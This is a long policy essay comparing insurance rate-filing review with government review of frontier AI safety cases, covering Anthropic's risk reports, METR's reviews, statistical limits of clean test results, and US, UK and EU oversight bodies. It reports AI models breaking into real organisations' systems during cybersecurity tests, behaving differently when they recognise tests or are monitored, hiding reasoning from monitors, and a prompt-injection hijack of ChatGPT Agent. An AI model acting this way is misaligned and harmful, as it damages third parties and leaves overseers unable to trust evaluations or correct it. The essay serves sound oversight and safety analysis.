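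Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada thought the pressure could be subtler than an explicit charge. An insurer might assume that costs will grow by 7% a year in one state when 3% would also be defensible. Over two years, the higher assumption raises the rate by about 8% (1.07² / 1.03² ≈ 1.08), and the filing doesn't mention another state. Niami said that regulators should pursue any actuary who did this, but asked for evidence that it happens.

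Premiums are a poor measure of how well a department reviews requests. A department that cut three percentage points from every requested increase without reading the filing would lower premiums and look effective in a study of prices. But it would also deny some insurers money they needed to pay claims, and it would leave unfair price differences between customers in place.

### Legal power and expertise

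A department needs both the power to refuse a rate and someone who can tell whether it should. Comparisons of state laws measure only the power to refuse. In the Illinois dispute over State Farm's 2025 increase, the department analyzed the increase but had no power to refuse it.

A state can have rate review laws and still not review rates. The Healthcare Value Hub, a health policy resource, reported that Alaska had health rate review laws but did not follow them, and that premiums for 2015 rose by more than 10% in every region of the state. In Florida, the legislature stopped the department from reviewing some health plans for two years, and premiums rose by more than 10% in many regions. These figures have no comparison group, so they don't show how much a review would have saved. Because law and practice can differ, a researcher who classifies states by statute may put a state in the wrong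 group.

Expert review can sometimes lead an insurer to change its rates even when the regulator has little legal power to refuse them. In 2010 Anthem Blue Cross sought a 39% increase for individual health insurance customers in California, where the state then had little authority to refuse such rates. An independent actuary working for the state found errors in the company's calculations. Anthem withdrew the request and asked for an average increase of 14%, with a maximum of 20%. The original request had already attracted national attention, so public pressure probably helped, but the actuary gave critics specific errors to point to.

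The Allstate filings suggest a similar division. Arkansas allowed the retention model because of its law. New Mexico approved a filing without reviewing it, so more power to refuse would have made no difference. In Maryland, the reviewers had the power to refuse and also asked for data the company had not originally supplied.

A researcher could measure the effect of expertise separately by following departments whose only modeller leaves while the law stays the same. If objections about model design largely stopped and approvals came faster, that would be good evidence that the modeller had been finding problems. The NAIC's staffing surveys and public filing records would provide part of the data.

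Many reviewers still need more basic training. The NAIC's rate-filing course in March 2026, for regulators who had passed few or no actuarial exams, drew more than 140 people. It covered topics such as cost trends and how far to trust small samples. The organisers planned to extend it to more types of insurance but leave out predictive modelling.

### What auditors found in the files

State auditors have occasionally checked how departments reach their decisions. South Carolina's Legislative Audit Council examined filings from around 2005 to 2007. Insurance Journal reported that 73 of the 75 workers' compensation filings they reviewed were missing information. In coastal property insurance, 9 of 36 filings contained no evidence of a review or no explanation of the decision.

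Scott Richardson, the state's insurance director, called the report unfair. He said that 55% of the workers' compensation filings dated from a period when the law exempted insurers from filing the documents, and that the rest typically lacked only a checklist. His first point is good, but it doesn't account for more than 30 incomplete filings from outside that period. On coastal property, the department said its analysts had reviewed everything necessary but hadn't put a checklist in the file.

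The same auditors found signs of real review. The department had asked for more information when it doubted an increase, made some companies accept smaller increases and refused some requests. Most of its records on car, life and health insurance rates were adequate.

The Florida Auditor General (2013) recommended that the state's insurance office require staff to document the reasoning and judgements behind their decisions on property and casualty rates. Florida had one of the larger groups of actuaries in the country, so departments with more staff can keep poor records too.

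When an explanation is missing, the reviewer may still have made the right decision, but nobody can later tell whether the approval was careful, and a new reviewer can't learn what her predecessor accepted and why. Checking for documents is the easier part of an audit. To find out whether a department had missed a bad rating factor, the auditors would have needed an actuary to review the filings again.

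### Rubber stamps and suppressed rates

Critics accuse the same departments of approving both too much and too little. Kevin Hennosy, a former public affairs manager at the NAIC, made the first charge in *Actuaries at Play* (2022), a column about the regulators' white paper on predictive models. He described the white paper's best practices as help for a reviewer who "wants to appear to understand" what she is about to rubber-stamp. He argued that states lack the resources to regulate these models and pretend to do so instead.

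Hennosy cited no filings as evidence. New Mexico routinely approved filings without reviewing them, which supports his claim better than anything in his column. But his claim was too sweeping. Reviewers in Maryland, Florida and Georgia rejected a complicated plan from one of the country's largest insurers, and Pennsylvania's reviewers argued over a single factor until the insurer dropped it.

Insurers make the opposite complaint, that regulators delay or cut rate increases that insurers' costs justify. Mike Goldman of the consulting firm Perr & Knight told regulators that a company that can't get adequate rates may stop taking new customers, reduce coverage or leave the state. Results from Oh and colleagues support part of this complaint. But Stolyarov said that some large insurers had initially sought bigger wildfire-related increases in Nevada, on profitable business, than in California,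 although Nevada's wildfire risk is hundreds of times lower.

Both charges can be true of one department. Voters and politicians notice an average increase of 20%, so the department has a strong reason to resist it even when the insurer's losses are real. A change in rating factors that leaves the average unchanged attracts much less attention. Allstate told Georgia that its plan would not harm customers because it was revenue neutral, with increases and reductions cancelling out overall. A department could strongly resist average increases but approve a plan like that with little scrutiny, and customers would then get prices that were too low in total and unfairly divided among them.

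### Why approval rates cannot settle the argument

Counting the filings a department refuses is a poor test of the rubber-stamp charge, because it would miss most of the successes described here. Maryland recorded the Allstate filing as withdrawn, and Florida and Louisiana let the company withdraw its plan. Pennsylvania's filing with the 1,000% surcharge counts as an approval because the department approved it after the surcharge was removed.

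Comparing the increase an insurer requested with the increase it received is also misleading. Shan Ge of New York University raised this problem in *Discussion of "Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance"*. If regulators usually cut requests heavily, insurers will ask for more than they want. An insurer that needs 8% and expects to lose a third of its request will ask for 12%. The department can then report saving customers four percentage points when it has saved them nothing. Nevada's regulators have estimated substantial savings from reducing proposed increases, but it is hard to tell how much of that was real without knowing what insurers would have requested if they hadn't expected cuts.

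The effect can reverse when insurers expect a careful reviewer and correct their filings before sending them. The two departments below are imaginary.

| | Department with a strict reputation | Department with a lax reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Filings received | 100 | 100 |
| Filings with a serious fault | 5 | 40 |
| Faulty filings that reviewers refuse | 4 | 4 |
| Filings approved | 96 | 96 |
| Faulty filings approved | 1 | 36 |

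Both departments approve 96% of filings. The strict department has most of its effect before a filing arrives, so a record of its decisions would not show that effect. In practice, nobody can fill in the second row or the last, because a fault that the reviewer misses stays unknown unless a lawsuit, a journalist or a later reviewer uncovers it.

A department could estimate the missing numbers by having a second team review the same filings without seeing the first team's work. Suppose the first team finds faults in 12 filings and the second finds faults in 10, of which 6 are the same. The first team has caught 60% of the second team's faulty filings, which suggests that its 12 are about 60% of a total of 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so both have missed about four. The method assumes that a fault missed by one team is no more likely to be missed by the other. If neither team has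 a modeller, both will tend to miss the same faults, and the true number will be higher than the estimate.

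## How does a frontier AI safety case differ from a rate filing as a thing to review?

An insurer's claims records eventually reveal a bad rating factor, even if every reviewer missed it. A reviewer of a frontier AI model has no such record, because the worst harms people fear from these models have not happened. The developer has to argue that they won't happen, and the reviewer has to judge that argument.

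A safety case sets out that argument and the evidence for it. Companies that build or run nuclear power plants have to produce them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggested that governments might require one from AI developers before a large training run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already publishes risk reports that come close to being safety cases.

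### Claim, argument and evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. Its most clearly structured part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's main claim there is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of 15 July. It supports this with eight smaller claims, several of which have sub-claims.

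| Part | What Anthropic offers | What a reviewer would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | How low is "low"? Which models, uses and dates does it cover? |
| Argument | Eight claims about what the models can do, how they tend to behave and whether safeguards would stop them | If all eight were true, would the main claim follow? Which of them depend on the same assumption? |
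| Evidence | Tests of behaviour, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, and results from monitoring | Would the evidence look different if the claim were false? Who chose the tests? |

Anthropic's rating of "low" is hard to check because it comes with no number that a reviewer could test, as a rate reviewer can test a filed factor of 1.50 against an indicated 1.28. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company had rated the same risk "very low" in February and raised it because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether the risk rose from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

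The argument is easier to examine. Anthropic has already observed some misaligned behaviour and argues that the expected harm from it is low (Claim 2). It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has an undiscovered severe fault that affects everything it does (Claim 3). An undiscovered fault that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, so the company argues instead that the expected harm from such faults is low (Claim 4). Claims 5 and 6 concern safeguards. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

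The reasoning roughly follows this formula:

expected harm = chance the fault exists × harm if nothing stops it × chance safeguards fail

Suppose the chance of a severe fault is 1% and safeguards fail 10% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance of an unchecked fault is 0.1%. But a fault that makes a model misbehave might also make it better at avoiding detection. If safeguards failed 60% of the time when that fault was present, the chance would be 0.6%. A reviewer therefore has to check whether each estimate still holds when other parts of the safety case fail.

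Much of the rest depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If Claim 1 is true, the fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any, but otherwise it proves little. A reviewer with a week should probably spend most of it on Claim 1.

Part of Claim 5 is a chain of four steps. A model that set out to do harm would probably try many times, some of the attempts would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, the company would notice at least one, and it would then prevent a catastrophe. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, the whole chain would have a 66% chance (0.9⁴). Repeated attempts make detection more likely, since a monitor that detects 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of detecting at least one of ten if its misses are independent. But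 a monitor that cannot recognise that kind of action will miss all ten.

A trained generalist could do some of this work. She could check that each claim has evidence behind it, that the model names and dates match, and that the limitations near the end do not undermine a claim near the start. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes and that awareness of being tested is more common. She could see that these affect Claims 1 and 3, but she would need a specialist to tell her how much. Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the assessment. That review may catch errors in the reasoning, but it is hardly independent.

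### How the two compare

| | Rate filing | Frontier AI safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory | In the US, mostly the developer's own published framework |
| Past outcomes | Years of claims | Incidents and near misses, but no catastrophe |
| Methods | Established for GLMs | New, with few agreed standards |
| Submitters | Hundreds of insurers | Perhaps five to ten leading developers |
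| Speed of change | A few filings a year at most for one product | More capable models within months |
| Secrecy | The public can often read the filing | The developer withholds much of the evidence |
| Undoing a mistake | Refunds and new rates | Possible for some harms and impossible for others |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. New York's RAISE Act makes a similar demand, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026). Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice, developers define their own risk tiers, including at least one that no current model has reached. The government does not specify how much risk is too much in any of these three cases. China's system is closer to insurance approval because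 providers of public AI services must pass a security assessment before release, but its rules mostly concern harmful content and security.

The American laws require each developer to set its own standards and keep to them, as if each insurer had to define "excessive" for itself. A developer can also change its standards. In the August report, Anthropic revised its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons, and assessed its models in the same document. The revisions may have been improvements, since few people had tried to write such thresholds before. But a reviewer should compare the old and new wording, as she would compare current and proposed rating factors.

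One critic, Nathan Calvin, complained that Anthropic had also dropped its commitment to slow or stop development if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful to a company working with immature methods, but it leaves a reviewer with fewer commitments to hold the company to.

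**Past outcomes.** AI developers lack a history of catastrophes, but they have detailed records of what their models did. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the scan missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, a third-party evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

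No insurer could search its past so thoroughly. But a clean record is only as reliable as the search behind it, and Anthropic missed the fourth incident for about seven months even though the evidence was in its own files. The incident came to light only because an outsider was due to see those files. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out a similar lapse, an eleven-month gap in an automated filter against chemical and biological misuse. After finding the gap, Anthropic concluded that the risk of such misuse had been higher than it had thought.

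**Methods.** State regulators could write 79 questions about generalized linear models (GLMs) because actuaries had used these models for years and knew how they tended to fail. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and their limits poorly understood. Some older tests no longer help, including Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability, because models do so well on them that a higher score is either impossible or uninformative.

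Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses and gather new evidence than check a developer's safety case. She may be right that scarce experts would learn most that way, but a government that must decide next month has to judge the evidence that exists, and asking for a safety case is one way to find out which claims lack evidence.

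The small number of submitters is the strongest point in favour of AI review. Belfield estimated in 2024 that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, each able to do a frontier training run only once or twice a year. Anthropic publishes risk reports more often than that, every three to six months. If ten developers each submitted four safety cases a year, regulators would have 40 to review, compared with more than 20,000 approved rate filings in ZestyAI's data.

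If ten people spent four weeks on each case, the reviews would take 1,600 person-weeks a year, enough work for about 35 full-time reviewers. State insurance departments employed nearly three times as many property and casualty actuaries in 2020, spread over dozens of offices. A single team could also learn each developer's methods and remember what it had asked last time, which Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada described as a large part of a rate reviewer's skill.

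Reviewers of AI models can also run experiments. An actuary cannot repeat last year's hailstorms with different roofs, but a tester with access to a model can give it the same task a thousand times, change one detail and run it again, and may have the results the same day.

A rate reviewer in a prior approval state can finish before any customer pays the new price, but an AI reviewer who waits for a model's release may start after the company has used it internally for months. Some of the dangers described in Anthropic's report would begin during that internal use. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by mid-July it had released Mythos 5 and developed two successors to it, known as Model 1 and Model 2. Staff were already using Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data, though it was not available to the public.

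**Secrecy.** Insurers keep some trade secrets, but many states let the public read most of a rate filing. AI developers have good reasons to disclose less, because details of how a model works could help competitors or criminals. Cotra still wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists could judge whether an evaluator did competent work or was too friendly to its client.

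**Undoing a mistake.** An insurer that overcharged can send refunds. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one after letting anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats separately in Claim 5, which is sensible because a reviewer should demand much stronger evidence where nobody can correct an error.

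Reviewing a frontier model can itself cause harm, whereas reading a rate filing exposes nobody to the prices in it. AISI tested Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on, as was then its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

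### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a developer tests a model on 300 tasks in which it could misuse its access to a company's computers, and the model behaves properly every time. A reviewer with no statistical training might accept this as proof that the model is safe.

If the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

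(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the true failure rate were above about 1%, the developer would have seen at least one failure in 300 trials more than 95% of the time. Seeing none is therefore good evidence that the rate is below that. But a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true number may be much smaller, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

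For large numbers of trials, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of trials:

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Whether 10,000 failures would matter depends on what a failure is. A company might tolerate a model that occasionally opens a file it was told to leave alone. If one failure could shut down a hospital's computers, even the last row might not be reassuring. Actuaries face the same difficulty with hurricanes. AI testers can at least run more trials, if each one costs little and a computer can score it. Three million trials that each took an hour of an expert's time would occupy about 1,700 experts for a year.

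The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Developers often make many test tasks by rewording a few. If the 300 tasks were ten scenarios in 30 wordings each, and the wording did not affect what the model did, the developer would in effect have ten trials, and the upper bound would be 26%. A reviewer can check this by asking how the developer wrote the tasks and reading a sample, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

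The trials must also represent real use. Suppose all 300 involve office software, but customers will also let the model manage their bank payments. The bound would not apply to payments, however many office tasks the developer adds. An insurer makes a similar mistake if it prices coastal houses using claims from inland ones.

### When a model can tell that it is in a test

AI models sometimes show signs of recognising a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may behave differently when they do. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, the test results are unrepresentative, and nobody can see this by reading the tasks. Rate filings for home insurance don't have this problem, because an actuary's study doesn't change how often houses burn.

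Suppose the model recognises 90% of the 300 trials as tests, always behaves well in those, and never mistakes real work for a test. Only the other 30 trials then show how it behaves in real use. With no failures in those 30, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9.5%, or 95,000 failures in a million uses. If the model recognises every trial, the 300 results are consistent with any failure rate in real use, and three million more such trials would not help. The reviewer sees 300 passes in every case and does not know what share of the tests the model recognised.

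The assumption about real work matters too, because a model that often mistook its ordinary work for a test might behave well in both. A safety case should not depend on the model making that mistake.

Training can make test results less informative, just as an insurer can make a holdout test less informative by adjusting a pricing model until it passes. Cotra notes that developers report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on those tests.

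Even experts can struggle to interpret the evidence for a safety case. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the newer models were more aware of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The better results strengthen a safety case if they came from improved training, but if the models were more aware of being evaluated, they mainly show that the tests have become less informative. Both organisations have skilled staff, so a lack of expertise does not explain why they have not settled the question.

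A reviewer can look for clues in the reasoning that many models write out while working through a problem. If the model writes that a task looks artificial, the reviewer knows to discount the result. Late in 2026, however, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that this evidence was becoming less reliable. In AISI's tests, many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and have more control over what the written reasoning shows. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

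The models AISI tested included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Without writing out its working, it solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. If that continues, more capable models will tend to leave less written reasoning for a reviewer to read.

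If models also come to recognise more tests, reviewers will need the models' written reasoning more to judge which results to trust, just as that reasoning becomes less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitoring as a core approach to stopping an AI agent before it causes harm, so less informative reasoning would also weaken the safeguards in a safety case.

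Records of real use avoid the need to make an artificial task convincing, but someone has to notice the failures. If a monitor catches only half of them, 300 monitored uses with no alarm give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2% instead of 1%. If it catches none of the failures of a particular kind, the records put no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

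In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside assessment of the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August report. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They were like a rate reviewer who reads everything in the filing but cannot run the model or inspect the insurance claims behind it.

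Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced new terms that would give evaluators much more access.

METR's best guess was that the risk was low in July, as Anthropic had concluded. But it agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

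A developer can argue that a model could not cause a catastrophe, that it would not try to, or that someone would stop it. METR mostly accepted the first argument, which is usually the easiest to check because a tester can give the model a difficult task and see whether it succeeds. The reviewer still has to consider whether the model performed as well as it could. If it did, she doesn't need to know how it would use abilities it lacks.

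An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited stops holding as models improve. An insurance department might tolerate a doubtful surcharge because only 40 customers pay it, but it would have to review the surcharge again once 40,000 did. The next Claude model may be able to do what Mythos 5 and Model 2 could not, and Anthropic would then need stronger evidence about how the model tends to behave and whether safeguards would hold. METR found the report weakest on those points. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow.

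METR's doubt about the methods may matter more in the long run. As an invented example, if Anthropic's assessment would rate the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low and 70% of the time when it is high, a reviewer who initially put the chance of high risk at 20% would lower it only to about 16% after reading the report. A reviewer should therefore ask what result would have led the company to a different rating.

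The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. They led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This weakened the argument that Anthropic would notice a misaligned model and stop it, though it did not overturn METR's best guess, which rested on the models' limited abilities. A reader with only the public version would probably have trusted the safeguards too much, and technical skill would not have corrected this, because the evidence was missing. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish the finding.

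METR thought the conclusion was probably right but inadequately supported. An insurance department could have refused a filing for that reason, but no one had to act on METR's review. The review also appeared 97 days after the date the report covered, when Anthropic's staff had already been using Model 2 for months.

METR had previously found the reasoning weaker than the conclusion. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. The next month, METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence that the model was well aligned.

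METR had far more access for a review published in November, including a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. Anthropic had reported that its models had not crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research, but METR thought they plausibly had. The additional access helped METR examine that specific claim, though neither side could be certain because much of the evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way.

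The public could check less of this work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Florida's hurricane commission also examines trade secrets in private, but its members then vote in public, and insurers may not use a model that fails.

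## What staff, access and powers do governments have for reviewing frontier AI?

No official had to approve Anthropic's August risk report, and none could have rejected it. At the end of 2026, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had no laws requiring developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model.

Some laws require disclosure, meaning a developer must publish documents or send them to an official but doesn't have to wait for an answer. Government teams also test models when developers agree to give them access. Approval before release would work like prior approval in insurance.

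A government without an approval law may still be able to take a model off the market. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market for nearly three weeks.

### Three government teams

The UK's AISI is the largest specialist testing body of the three. The US equivalent, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

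ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million.

| | UK AISI | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | "Tiny" (November 2026) | More than 125, including lawyers and policy staff (2025) |
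| Budget | About $80 million a year (November 2026) | $10 million a year (November 2026) | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Pay | Up to about £145,000 for technical staff (2025) | Federal pay scales | EU civil service pay scales |
| Access to models | By agreement, sometimes before release (2026) | By agreement, sometimes before release (2026) | Can demand access (since August 2026) |
| Testing record | More than 30 models (by December 2025) | Has stopped publishing its reports (2026) | Power to test began in August 2026 |
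| Legal powers | Cannot demand or block a model (2025) | None of its own (2026) | Can demand information, seek a recall and impose fines (since August 2026) |

If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. That would be just enough for the 35 or so full-time reviewers needed for 40 safety cases a year, if CAISSI did nothing else. Florida's insurance office has five times CAISSI's budget.

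AISI is in a much better position. Its chief scientist in 2025, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has recruited other researchers who could have worked for the leading developers. Its top salary is high for the British government, though the companies can pay several times as much. A skilled team can still make serious mistakes. During AISI's cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, the model affected real organisations.

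The EU has nearly the opposite mix, with strong legal powers but only some of its staff working on frontier models. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of outside help in assessing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. If contractors do most of the testing, the office will need staff who can tell when a contractor has missed something, as an insurance department does.

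Most other governments have less capacity to review frontier AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were, using public information up to the end of August. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The method misses expertise that governments keep secret, and it gives credit for arrangements on paper that may not work in practice.

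### Losing directors in Washington

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns left within a week of his appointment in April 2026. Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, relayed a Washington Post report that officials had pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been filling in as director.

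Insurance departments tolerate some conflicts of interest to hire experts, and governments reviewing AI may have to do the same. Few people outside the leading AI developers have trained a frontier model, so a government that won't hire people who have worked for those developers will have very few candidates with that experience. It could instead limit what those hires work on, for example by keeping a former Anthropic employee out of decisions about Anthropic.

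In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

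Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. A $10 million agency with no permanent head needs a political backer, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that backer has interfered, because CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

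Technical work also appears to be continuing. In July, NIST launched a platform that grades models in selected areas using data it doesn't release (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Secret test data works like an insurer's holdout data, because a developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen.

CAISSI gets some of its tests from companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of tests meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Scale AI, which built it, sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. These ties don't make the benchmark unsound, but CAISSI should have a chemist of its own check whether the questions measure dangerous ability, particularly before using them on one of Meta's models.

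### A government test that led to a repair

A 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent shows what a small government team can do when a developer cooperates. The product could use a computer on a customer's behalf, including websites where the customer had logged in. OpenAI gave CAISI early access so its staff could learn how the system worked, and they tested it further after its release on 17 July.

They found two previously unknown security flaws. They could get past the agent's protections by combining conventional software weaknesses with an attack that took over its instructions. An attacker could then have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

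AISI was working separately with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. It had begun in May and received unusually deep access, including versions of the models with some protections removed. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to make engineering changes, retrain filters and change how it enforced its policies.

OpenAI published its account of both projects on 12 September, 57 days after it released ChatGPT Agent. The account omits how many people worked on the tests and how much computing power the tests used, so it is little help to a government planning a budget.

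CAISI's test clearly meets the criteria of information, detection and effect. Timeliness is more doubtful, because customers were already using the product when the team finished. The effect also depended on OpenAI's cooperation, which was easy to get because fixing a security flaw is a small burden on a developer and protects its reputation. Cooperation would be much harder to get if CAISI found a model too dangerous to release, and CAISI had no power to enforce such a finding.

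### What developers must submit

California and New York have laws on frontier models, and the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models more widely. The US federal measures of 2026 are an executive order and an export control letter to one company.

| Measure | What the developer must submit or publish | Can anyone refuse permission before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model may pose systemic risk; documents on request | No, but the Commission can act once a model is on the market |
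| California SB 53 | Safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety protocols, incident reports | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; access is voluntary | No |
| Export control letter of June 2026 | A licence application for two named models | Yes, for exports and access by foreign nationals |

The EU rules resemble file and use in insurance. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice also give the AI Office a report on each such model's risks by the time they put it on the market, but they do not have to wait for the office to agree with it.

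The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, appoint outside experts to test it, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a recall does little good if criminals have already copied the model's weights, or if the harm happened inside the company before release.

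**California's SB 53** applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Outsiders can easily miss internal use, so the summaries could be valuable if someone at the office can interpret them.

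They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition is narrow enough that it might not cover an escaped model that damaged only other people's computers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but no state official approves the framework or the model.

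From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's insurance regulator, to assess large frontier developers. The department's actuaries can't test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but the department has long experience of asking companies for evidence, protecting trade secrets and keeping track of what it has asked before. It could use that experience if it also hired people who can test AI models.

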